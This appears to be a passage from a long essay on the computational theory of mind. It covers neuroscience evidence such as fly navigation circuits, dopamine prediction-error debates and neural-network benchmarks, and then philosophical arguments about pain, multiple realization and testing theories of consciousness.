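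The other methods gave results that looked just as promising. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms much like the brain's, but they were by-products. Jonas and Kording also tested whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Together, these results did not reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions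 that engineering students learn.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, and they did not reveal how the chip processes information. Since the chip does compute, the failure of these methods to reveal a computation in the brain would be only weak evidence that there isn't one. Tuned neurons and brain rhythms are also weak evidence about which computation a brain performs, because the chip has close equivalents of both.

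Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, blame the way Jonas and Kording treated behaviour. Nobody was playing the games, and the data covered ten seconds of start-up. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first work out what the game requires, such as keeping score and responding to the joystick, and then look for the parts that do it. Their model case is the barn owl. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Nerve fibres delay the signals by different amounts, and each cell in a row fires only when signals from both ears reach it together, so which cell fires depends on where the sound came from. Researchers later found a circuit much like this in barn owls. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so analysing the problem can guide the search for a mechanism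 but does not establish which algorithm an animal uses.

Jonas and Kording don't really disagree. They say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that destroying transistors would have been more informative if they could also have controlled the code the chip was running. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to the lack of a theory about which structures do which jobs, not a lack of data. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines success as a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. The chip's full wiring diagram doesn't meet that standard because, although it is faithful enough to run the games, it doesn't summarize the computation.

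### How a fly adds vectors

The fruit fly's navigation system is probably the clearest case of a circuit that meets the stricter standard. A fly in a crosswind may face north while drifting north-east. To keep track of where it is, it needs to know which way it is travelling as well as which way it is facing.

Neuroscientists already knew that flies have a compass. At any moment, one patch of a ring-like array of cells, called EPG cells, is especially active, and this patch, or "bump", moves around the array as the fly turns. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a second bump, in cells called hΔB, that indicates the direction of travel. They held flies in place inside a cylinder of lights. A bright dot moved when the fly tried to turn, like a distant landmark, and a field of dimmer dots streamed past as if the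 fly were drifting in one of six directions. The angle between the two bumps matched the angle of the simulated drift. (The flies weren't going anywhere, so the signal was wrong, as a representation can be.)

The proposed computation has three steps:

1. Split the fly's movement into components along four axes, which point 45° and 135° to the left and right of its head.
2. Rotate the axes by the compass heading, so that they refer to the world and not to the fly's body.
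3. Add the four components.

Suppose a fly faces east, which is 90° clockwise from north, and drifts 30° to the right of where it is facing, at a speed of 1. Each component is the cosine of the angle between its axis and the direction of drift, or zero if the cosine is negative.

| Axis, relative to the head | Component | Axis, relative to north |
|---|---|---|
| 45° right | cos 15° = 0.97 | 135° |
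| 45° left | cos 75° = 0.26 | 45° |
| 135° right | 0 | 225° |
| 135° left | 0 | 315° |

Adding 0.97 in the direction 135° to 0.26 in the direction 45° gives a vector of length 1 at 120°, which is the heading of 90° plus the drift of 30°.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains why the fly has four axes rather than the two on graph paper. These cells pass on a signal only when excited, so they cannot represent negative components, and it takes two sets of cells to cover both directions along one line.

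Cells can add vectors if each vector takes the form of a wave of activity across a row of cells. The activity of the cell at position x is:

activity = L × cos(x − θ)

The height of the wave, L, is the length of the vector, and the position of its peak, θ, is the vector's direction. Adding two such waves cell by cell gives another wave of the same kind, whose height and peak position are the length and direction of the vector sum. Each cell therefore contributes to the vector addition by adding up its inputs.

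Lyu and colleagues found four populations of cells with activity of this shape. All four receive the compass signal, so their waves peak at the heading, but their connections to hΔB cells then shift the waves. Two of the populations connect to hΔB cells an eighth of the way along the structure to one side or the other, a shift of 45°. The other two have the same offset but connect to the input ends of hΔB cells, and each cell's output end is half the structure away. That adds 180°, so their waves end up 135° to either side of the heading.

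The heights of the waves rose and fell with the direction of drift, as the components should. Lyu and colleagues added the four waves, using the recorded heights, to predict where the hΔB bump would be. The prediction had no adjustable parameters and agreed very well with the recordings, though it assumed that all four populations contribute equally. Weighting the populations by the number of connections each makes also gave good agreement.

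The recordings also let researchers distinguish between procedures that give the same answer, which they could not do from the final bump alone. A circuit could find the direction of travel by adding the drift angle directly to the heading, but then it would not need components at 45° and 135°.

To check that the components matter, Lyu and colleagues interfered with the cells:

| Change | Prediction | Result |
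|---|---|---|
| Block the compass cells' output | The travel signal loses contact with the outside world | There was still a bump, but it stopped following the landmark |
| Silence the cells for the two rear axes | With no simulated drift, the travel signal stays closer to the heading | It did |
| Excite the cells for the two rear axes | The travel signal points backwards | It moved about 180° from the heading |
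| Inhibit the cells for the two front axes | The travel signal points backwards | It moved 180° on average |

This is much better evidence than a list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs. Exciting the rear cells made the fly's brain indicate the opposite direction, rather than simply breaking the system. Adding the vectors would produce the same error if the rear ones were too long. It would have counted strongly against the model if the bump had followed the heading during sideways drift, if the recorded waves had added up to the wrong angle, or if lengthening the rear vectors had only made the bump fainter.

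In the interference experiments, Lyu and colleagues recorded from cells that get much of their input from hΔB cells, rather than from hΔB cells themselves. These cells track the direction of travel closely but not identically. In most of those experiments, they had to leave out about 70% of the flies because they flew poorly. The circuit responds to speed mainly when the fly travels forwards, so it computes direction better than a full vector. Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, reported the same transformation in the same part of the brain, though the two studies share two authors.

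Lyu and colleagues suggest that the fly uses the result to compare its direction of travel with a goal, but they didn't test that. The suggestion is more plausible because *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related circuit that compares the compass heading with a goal direction and produces a steering signal.

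The explanatory claim seems literally true of this circuit. The rule concerns the heights and positions of waves, so it is medium-independent, and researchers can record and change the intermediate results. Critics who favour dynamical explanations can describe the same cells with differential equations, but their equations would have to include the four components. None of this shows that human reasoning works similarly.

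### Dopamine and prediction error

The best-known computational claim about the mammalian brain is that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards that drive the learning models described earlier. It comes from work in the 1990s by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Monkeys received drops of juice, and their dopamine neurons responded when the juice was unexpected. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue and not to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual, as *Addiction as a disorder of belief* recounts.

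An algorithm from computer science called temporal-difference learning produces the same pattern. At each moment it calculates:

error = reward now + value of this moment − value of the moment before

The value of a moment is the reward the animal expects to follow it, though most versions count distant rewards for less. Suppose the juice is worth 1. Before learning, every moment has a value of 0, so the juice gives an error of 1. After learning, the signal raises the value from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 1 at the signal. The later error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

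*Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reviews studies in which the activity of monkeys' neurons matched the theory quantitatively, and experiments on rats in which very brief artificial changes to dopamine firing were enough to affect learning.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that researchers had tested the theory only where a rival would make similar predictions. In their rival theory, ANCCR, animals learn by looking backwards. After an important event, such as a reward, the animal learns which events come before it more often than chance would predict, and dopamine signals that an event is important enough to look for its cause. Backward and forward associations can differ greatly. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the backward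 association is 100% and the forward one is 10%.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. This table shows four of the tests.

| Experiment | If dopamine signals prediction errors | On the backward-looking account | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drops of sugar water at random times to mice new to the laboratory | The response to sugar shrinks slightly as mice come to expect it | The response grows | It grew |
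| Compare drops that follow short and long waits | Larger response after short waits | Larger response after long waits | Larger after long waits |
| Lengthen the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
| Stop giving sugar after the tone | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | The response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |

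All eleven results favoured the backward-looking account. But the temporal-difference predictions depend on what the animal treats as a distinct situation, or "state". The third second after a tone might be a state, and so might the wait between trials. Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions about states. They acknowledged that temporal-difference theory might fit their data under other assumptions, and said that the freedom to choose these assumptions makes the theory "currently unfalsifiable".

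Defenders of prediction error replied with experiments as well as new assumptions. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour predicted a reward and then gave them extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original odour. When a different odour announced the extra rewards, these responses did not change. The backward-looking account has trouble explaining the difference, since in both cases the original odour comes before a smaller share of the rewards. A temporal-difference model can reproduce the result if it represents the time between trials suitably. In such a model, unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour signals less of an improvement.

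*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik et al., 2026) then tested the backward-looking account's surprising prediction that an animal unlearns a link between a tone and a reward when rewards arrive *without* the tone. Mice learned that sugar followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar. A second group heard A without sugar, mixed with B, which was still followed by sugar half the time. Both groups stopped licking when they heard A. When sugar started to follow A again, the first group relearned within a few trials. The second took as long as it had originally, and 40% of its mice never relearned. If the researchers suppressed dopamine when sugar followed B, the mice kept their memory of A.

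Some versions of the prediction-error theory explain lasting memories by supposing that the animal stores what it learns separately for different hidden contexts. To test them, the researchers first played A without sugar for five days, then gave the mice B with sugar. Those versions predict that the memory of A is protected by then, but the mice were slow to relearn it. This is good evidence for the backward-looking account, because that account made an unusual prediction and the researchers designed the experiment to separate the two theories.

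Evidence for temporal-difference errors has also become more direct. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory stimulated a type of neuron that feeds into the dopamine cells. Even in mice with no training, the dopamine cells fired in a burst and then, after a short delay, fell below their normal rate. A circuit that responds positively to its present input and negatively to its input a moment ago approximately subtracts the earlier value from the later one, as the formula requires. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the backward-looking account, says the finding doesn't "totally rule out" his model, which also calculates a difference between values.

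The original theory needs amending, whichever side is right about the algorithm. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral events, with no reward involved. This fits an experiment in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, where artificial bursts of dopamine led rats to associate a cue with whatever came next but didn't make the cue valuable.

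The dispute has lasted partly because researchers can't directly observe one input to the temporal-difference model, the set of states the animal distinguishes. In the fly, Lyu and colleagues recorded every quantity that went into the sum. Dopamine researchers can record the error, but they usually have to guess the states, and when a prediction fails, a different guess can make the model fit. Uchida's experiment helps because it controls the input directly. It would help more to measure an animal's states independently, then use them unchanged to predict its dopamine in a new task. Either outcome would be compatible with the computational theory of mind in general, since both theories are computational.

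### Does the brain need a read-write memory?

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King argued that the nervous system must have a mechanism, not yet found by neuroscientists, for writing down values, keeping them and reading them back, much as a Turing machine uses its tape. Their favourite example is a desert ant, which wanders about looking for food and then runs almost straight home. To do that, it has to keep a running total of its movements, and the total has to survive until the next addition in a form that the adding process can use. The ant's brain can't instead have a ready-made response for every possible journey, because there are far too many.

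Most neuroscientists think that memories consist of changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel objects that a synapse's strength depends on several things, such as how often two events occurred together and how much time separated them. You can't recover the interval from the strength, just as you can't recover two numbers from their sum. He therefore expects memories to be stored inside cells, perhaps in molecules.

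The best evidence for this comes from learned blinking. If a tone regularly comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The blink follows a pause in the firing of Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. The conventional explanation, which *Flow of Time* describes, is that the tone sets off activity in a huge population of smaller neurons called granule cells, with different cells active at different moments. A Purkinje cell can then learn when to pause by changing how it responds to the granule cells active at the right time.

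In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues bypassed the granule cells. As *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* explains, they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the fibres leading into the Purkinje cell, and the puff of air with stimulation of the fibre that normally signals it. The cell still learned to pause at the right time. For several intervals between the two stimuli, the pause was deepest about 75 milliseconds before the second was due. Blocking the neighbouring inhibitory cells didn't disrupt the timing, but blocking a particular receptor on the Purkinje cell did. The changing pattern in the granule cells can't explain this timing, because the experimenters supplied the input directly.

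Gallistel and colleagues interpret the result in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* as showing that a particular kind of cell stores a fact, the length of an interval. The cell may still store it in its synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which chemical reactions inside each synapse encode the interval. This differs from the textbook account, in which a synapse only becomes stronger or weaker, but it doesn't require a new kind of memory elsewhere in the cell. A normal animal may also use granule cells, and *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) lists both network and single-cell mechanisms.

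The result probably shows that one cell can store a duration, but Gallistel's argument needs more than that. A Purkinje cell reproduces its interval as a pause in firing, whereas the ant has to use its stored total in a calculation. To support Gallistel, researchers would need to find a stored value that other circuits can retrieve and combine with new values. Some independent evidence does suggest that memory doesn't depend on synaptic strength alone. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites findings in sea slugs and mammals that some long-term memories don't require lasting changes in synaptic strength. A network can also hold a value for a while as continuing activity, without anything like a Turing machine's tape. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* explores how the fly's wiring could keep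 track of the way home, so research on the fly may eventually test Gallistel's argument.

### Neither digital nor analog

Gallistel compares the brain to a computer with a tape, but Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argue that neural computation isn't digital. Digital computers process strings of digits, each of which belongs to one of a few types and has a definite place in its string. Analog computers, in the traditional sense, process quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Neural signals aren't continuous, because spikes either happen or don't. They aren't strings of digits either, because what usually matters is the rate and timing of the spikes, which can vary by any amount. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a third kind, which needs its own mathematical theory.

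The 2021 post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* treats neural processing as its own kind of computation, but still as computation, because its rules are medium-independent. They depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals. One reader, Navneet Chopra, asked why anyone should impose the terms of computer science on a biological process. Chopra would have a point if the rules turned out to depend on the chemistry of the signals too.

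Someone who thinks the brain is digital could divide time into short windows and write 1 for each window that contains a spike and 0 for each that doesn't. McCulloch and Pitts assumed something like this. But neurons don't generally fire in step, and nothing in the brain seems to fix where one window ends and the next begins, so the same spikes could be written as many different strings. The continuous variation in spike timing doesn't settle the question, because laptop voltages also vary continuously, and a laptop counts as digital because its circuits ignore small differences. Neuroscientists would have to show that neurons likewise ignore small differences in timing, and in many cases neurons don't.

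Corey Maley accepts that brains aren't digital but disputes the need for a third category. In *Toward Analog Neural Computation*, he treats analog computation as the manipulation of representations in which, roughly, a physical quantity goes up or down with whatever it represents, as the mercury in a thermometer does. The quantity can change in steps, so a system that uses spikes can still be analog. By this definition the fly's circuit is analog, since a higher wave stands for a longer component. The disagreement is largely about the word "analog", and an experiment is unlikely to settle it. The claim that neurons don't process digits is more substantial, and Piccinini reports in *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* that he knows of no refutation.

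### Networks that predict brain activity

Lyu and colleagues started with a hypothesis about one small circuit, but many researchers now start by training an artificial neural network to do a task, such as recognising objects. They then check whether activity inside the network predicts activity in a brain doing the same task. They show the same images to the network and to a monkey, use some of the images to find the weighted combination of network units that best matches each neuron's activity, and score the match on the remaining images. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks which recognised objects better also predicted neural activity better. The best one accounted for about half of the predictable variation in a high-level visual area, though its training used no brain data. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned this method into Brain-Score, a public ranking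 of networks by how well they match neural activity and behaviour.

Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that high scores on such tests are weak evidence about how people see. The tests don't usually vary one feature of the images while keeping the rest fixed, so a network can predict neurons' responses from the wrong feature. In photographs, for example, an object's shape and texture go together. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated them in images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified it as a cat, while standard networks mostly classified it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want modellers to test networks against the many controlled experiments psychologists have already done. Defenders of the benchmarks replied that the rankings should be kept and expanded to include such experiments,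 and that the alternatives rarely make predictions for arbitrary images.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, also in 2023, pointed out a fallacy in a common argument about neural networks. Researchers often assume that if a network works as the brain does, it will predict brain activity, and then conclude from its successful predictions that it works as the brain does. But a clockwork watch predicts the time on a digital one almost perfectly, though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. The assumption only lets researchers conclude from a failed prediction that the network works differently from the brain.

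This objection may be too strong, because a successful prediction can still make a theory more probable if its rivals didn't predict the same thing. Here, rival theories often made the same predictions. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks and found that some with very different designs predicted human visual cortex about equally well. At most one of those designs can match the brain's procedure in detail, so predicting well doesn't show that any of them does.

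Later results make it harder to treat the scores as a measure of progress towards the brain's algorithm. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf reported on more than 600 vision networks. As the networks grew, their behaviour became more like people's, but their match to neurons stopped improving. Language models had seemed even more successful. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that one predicted nearly all of the predictable activity in some recordings of people reading. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined those data in 2024 and found that the original analysis had trained and tested on moments close together in time, when brain activity is similar anyway. A feature that encoded only closeness in time did better than the language models. With a stricter split, simple features such as the length and position of a sentence, together with the meanings of individual words,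 explained most of what the models had predicted in the main data set. In 2025 the group extended the criticism to further analyses.

Some networks pass a more demanding test. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that would excite particular neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and many drove the neurons harder than any natural image they had tried. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to pick sentences that strongly raised or lowered activity in people's language areas. A correlation that held only for the original images or sentences would not have allowed this. But the researchers changed only what the monkeys and people saw, not the processing that followed. The experiments therefore show that a network captures what makes a neuron respond, but leave open how the brain produces the response. To test that, the researchers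 would need to change an intermediate quantity in the network and its supposed counterpart in the brain, and see whether the same error results in both, as Lyu and colleagues did with the rear vectors.

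## What could support or undermine the metaphysical claim

Neuroscientists could work out every computation in the human brain, as they nearly have for the fly's sense of direction, and still not know whether being in pain *is* being in a computational state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, treated that as an ordinary scientific question. He thought psychologists might discover that pain is a functional state, much as physicists discovered that temperature is molecular motion.

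### A hypothesis about pain

Temperature is molecular motion, although nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word "temperature". You can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, so the concepts of temperature and molecular motion are different even though they refer to the same thing. Similarly, you can know that you are in pain without knowing anything about your functional organisation, but that doesn't show that pain is something other than functional organisation.

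Putnam's hypothesis has four parts:

- Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the probability of each next state and output.
- Every such organism has a certain kind of functional organisation, which probably includes something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience.
- No such organism divides into parts that each have that kind of organisation. (This stops a swarm of bees from counting as one creature in pain.)
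- For each organisation of that kind there is a set of sensory inputs, presumably signals of damage, such that the organism is in pain exactly when it receives some of them.

Putnam admits that the first part of his hypothesis is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. The hypothesis gets its content from the kind of organisation it requires, which he leaves psychologists to specify. He also points out that the hypothesis is compatible with dualism, since a body with a soul could be an automaton too. Confirming it would therefore not show that minds are physical.

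Some philosophers objected that "pain is state S" predicts nothing that "pain always accompanies state S" doesn't also predict. Putnam agrees but notes that the same is true of light and electromagnetic radiation. If the radiation merely accompanied light, we could ask what light is and why the radiation always accompanies it. These questions no longer arise once we accept that light *is* the radiation. Identifying pain with a functional state would have the same advantage. It would also let psychologists explain why people in pain behave as they do, instead of only noting that the state and the behaviour occur together.

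Researchers first establish that pain and some functional state always occur together, which experiments could disprove. They then infer that the two are the same thing. More experiments of that kind can't support this inference, because the two would occur together whether they were identical or merely correlated.

### Does an identity explain a correlation?

Jaegwon Kim, who later became a leading critic of this inference, once described it sympathetically. *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris 2011) quotes an early paper in which Kim writes that a correlation "cries out for an explanation". On this reasoning, pain occurs whenever a certain brain state does because pain is that state, and the identity needs no explanation, just as nobody needs to explain why Cicero is Tully.

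By 2005 Kim had come to think that identities don't explain correlations at all. Scientists usually explain a correlation by finding an underlying process or a common cause, as when an electrical discharge causes both lightning and thunder. Besides, if pain is state S, then "pain accompanies S" only reports that S accompanies itself. Ned Block replies, in an argument Morris also discusses, that explanations depend on how we describe things. Physicists can explain why cooling H₂O makes its molecules form a lattice. To explain why cooling water makes it freeze, they also need to know that water is H₂O and that freezing is the forming of the lattice.

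Block's reply seems right, but it creates a problem for identity theorists. Morris argues that if identities can explain things by connecting two descriptions, one identity can explain another in the same way. If so, an identity theorist can't dismiss the question of why pain is state S by saying that identities never have explanations.

*Hypothetical Identities* (Eronen 2014) raises a more damaging problem by looking at how scientists came to accept identities. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave because the two travel at the same speed, not because they always occur together. If A is B, everything true of A is true of B, so each further property is a test of the identity. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz found that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere, as light does.

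Co-occurrence alone is much weaker evidence. Every animal with a heart has a circulatory system and vice versa, yet having a heart isn't the same property as having a circulatory system.

Eronen criticizes the claim that experiences are brain states, but the criticism applies equally to the claim that they are functional states. Suppose psychologists proposed a computational state for pain, and its values tracked people's ratings as pain built up, faded with distraction or appeared in a missing limb. That would resemble Hertz's tests and be good evidence about pain's causal role. Physicists accept that heat is molecular energy because molecular energy does everything heat does. If belief is nothing more than a causal role, finding a computation that filled that role would settle what belief is. But the feel of pain doesn't seem to consist in what pain causes, and researchers can compare its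 properties only through what people say and do.

*Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, a paper in *Philosophiques*, rejects the inference from correlations to the identity but defends another that starts from mental causation. Pain makes people wince, and so does something in the nervous system. If pain is that thing, the wince doesn't have two separate causes. This seems a better argument, though a dualist who thinks experiences have no effects won't accept that pain causes wincing.

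### Octopuses and brain maps

Putnam's main evidence concerned multiple realization, in which different physical states underlie the same mental state in different creatures. If pain is a physical state of the brain, that same state must occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus that feels pain, and in nothing that can't. If a mammal and an octopus could share even one psychological state, such as hunger, while differing in the underlying physical state, the general theory that mental states are brain states would be false. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that they could. He conceded that the physical states might turn out to be alike, since octopuses and mammals independently evolved very similar eyes.

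Putnam's evidence that hungry animals share a *functional* state is weaker than it looks. For example, we don't call an animal thirsty unless it seeks water and stops when it has drunk enough, so all thirsty animals must share some functional organisation. Putnam himself calls the similarity an artefact of how we identify the state.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that Putnam describes minds coarsely and brains finely. Octopuses and people both get hungry if that means they look for food, but they look for different foods in different ways. If their hunger is described in that much detail, it differs, as their brains do. If it is described coarsely enough to match, their brains may also match when described as coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists rely on similarities between species. Brodmann compared 55 species when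 he drew his map of the cortex in 1909, and he gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers later worked out how human vision divides into separate pathways largely by studying monkeys with brain damage. That would hardly have worked if each species carried out the same functions in its own way.

But people and monkeys inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we would expect similar brains whether or not minds could run on different ones. *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002) argues that the relevant cases are traits that evolved independently. The octopus is therefore a much better test than the monkey, because our last common ancestor with it lived more than 500 million years ago. In mammals, learning depends partly on a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, which often requires a molecule called the NMDA receptor. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues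 found a similar increase in a part of the octopus brain involved in learning, but it didn't need that receptor. Whether this counts as the same mechanism depends on whether we compare synapses or molecules, so the dispute about detail arises again.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose a standard for what counts as multiple realization. Two physically different things qualify only if they do the same job in different ways. A red corkscrew and an unpainted one don't qualify, because paint doesn't change how a corkscrew opens bottles. By this standard, they think true cases are much rarer than philosophers had assumed, and they defend a modest version of the view that mental states are brain states.

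Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's functions severely limit what could perform them. Besides sending spikes, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, and to ATP, which also supplies cells with energy. Non-neuronal cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they help to control startle responses. A replacement part would have to handle all of this at the right speed and alter itself as a living cell does. Cao doubts that any very different material could. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow skills under restricted conditions, because artificial networks already reproduce some of them.

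This isn't an argument against functionalism. Mental states could be functional states even if, given the chemistry of our world, only something very like a brain could have them. In that case the sufficiency claim might also be true, but no computer would satisfy it. So a lack of multiple realization wouldn't refute the metaphysical claim, and the findings that would count against it are rather different:

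| Finding | What it would count for or against |
|---|---|
| Octopus and human hunger use different brain mechanisms but share a detailed pattern of causes and effects | Against identifying hunger with a brain state; some support for a functional state |
| Octopuses and people share a mental state, but no computation specific enough to distinguish that state from others | Against the identity claim |
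| A chemical change removes a mental state but leaves the relevant computations exactly as they were | Against both the identity claim and the sufficiency claim |

For memory or reasoning, researchers could look for the chemical change described in the last row by testing what people can do. It is hard to see how they could do this for experience, because people describe their experiences using the same computations that the change leaves unaltered.

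### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that such a change is impossible because experience is an organizational invariant, which means it stays the same as long as the pattern of interaction among a system's parts does. He calls this pattern the system's *causal topology*. For a mind, the pattern has to be described in enough detail to determine behaviour, and Chalmers expects the right level of description to be that of neurons or higher.

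His argument about gradually replacing neurons with silicon chips goes like this:

1. Suppose that experience isn't an organizational invariant. Then two systems could have the same causal topology but different experiences, perhaps because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon.
2. We could turn the neural system into the silicon one gradually, replacing neurons with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did.
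3. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. Say that one sees red where the other sees blue.
4. Take the neural system, install the other's silicon circuit beside the matching neural one, and add a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue.
5. The causal topology stays the same, so the system behaves as before and is disposed to say the same things. It can't notice the change.
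6. It is absurd that someone's experience could flip back and forth between red and blue without their being able to notice. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Cao's evidence bears on step 2, because if only something very like a neuron can do everything a neuron does, nobody could build the silicon system. The principle that the same organisation brings the same experience might still be true, as Cao says, but we would learn little about actual computers from the argument.

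The more serious objection is to the last two steps. Chalmers says we should define noticing functionally, so a system that works exactly as before can't have noticed anything. But then the change goes unnoticed by definition, and someone who thinks experience depends on neurons already expects that. On their view, experience can change without any change in function, and calling this absurd simply rejects the view. If noticing isn't functional, the person might notice the change after all. Chalmers replies that this would be "a thin event indeed", a thought that couldn't affect anything the person went on to think or say.

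The argument does make it hard to deny that experience is an organizational invariant. Anyone who denies it has to accept that an alert, rational person's experience of a tomato could keep switching between red and blue while they sincerely report that nothing is changing. Real people sometimes misjudge their experience badly. In Anton's syndrome, for instance, people who have lost their sight after brain damage insist that they can see. But the damage has changed how their brains work, whereas the person in the thought experiment has nothing wrong with their reasoning.

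### The trouble with reports

Carrying out the operation wouldn't settle whether the metaphysical claim is true. In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider proposed a similar "chip test", in which surgeons replace parts of a patient's brain with microchips and the patient reports whether any experience is missing. If some is, and better chips don't restore it, chips of that type probably can't support consciousness. If none is missing, they probably can.

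David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". Anyone who seriously doubts that a chip can support experience should also doubt the patient's word, since a chip that copies the neurons' signals will make the patient say the same things whether or not the experience remains. A report that nothing has changed would therefore convince only people who already trusted such reports. A report that colours have disappeared would also be hard to interpret, because the chip must have sent different signals to the rest of the brain and so wasn't a functional duplicate. Repeated failures would be evidence about Cao's question of whether other materials can do what neurons do, but not about whether a perfect duplicate would have experiences.

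Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, state this difficulty as a general result. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers use it to predict a person's experience from brain data, then compare the prediction with the experience they separately infer from what the person says or does. If the theory predicts that someone is seeing a cat and they report a dog, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

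Suppose a theory says that only networks with feedback loops are conscious. Engineers can "unfold" a network with loops into a larger network that has no loops but gives the same outputs. The table shows what happens if both networks report seeing red.

| Network | Report | Experience inferred from the report | Experience the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | "Red" | Red | Red |
| Without loops, same outputs | "Red" | Red | None |

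The theory's prediction and the inference from reports disagree about the network without loops. Kleiner and Hoel prove that this problem arises for every theory with more than one possible prediction, provided the data behind the predictions can vary independently of the reports. For any report, some system could produce it while the theory predicted a different experience, so either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. A theory could avoid the mismatch by basing its predictions on the reports themselves, or on whatever is available for report. But then predictions and reports could never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory.

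One argument contrasts consciousness with temperature, Putnam's own example. Physicists can measure the energy of a gas's molecules and separately measure its temperature with a thermometer. Consciousness researchers have no equivalent of the thermometer, because on the usual assumptions the brain's physical state determines both the brain scan and the subject's report.

One response is to trust reports only from human beings. Kleiner and Hoel reject this because it would mean ignoring an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain, and because interventions on human brains might create the same mismatches. Human reports still seem a reasonable place to start, since other people's brains are built like our own. The main problem is that the sufficiency claim covers anything that performs the right computations, so evidence from humans alone can't establish it without assuming that experience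 in people depends on the computations and not on the tissue, which is the point in dispute.

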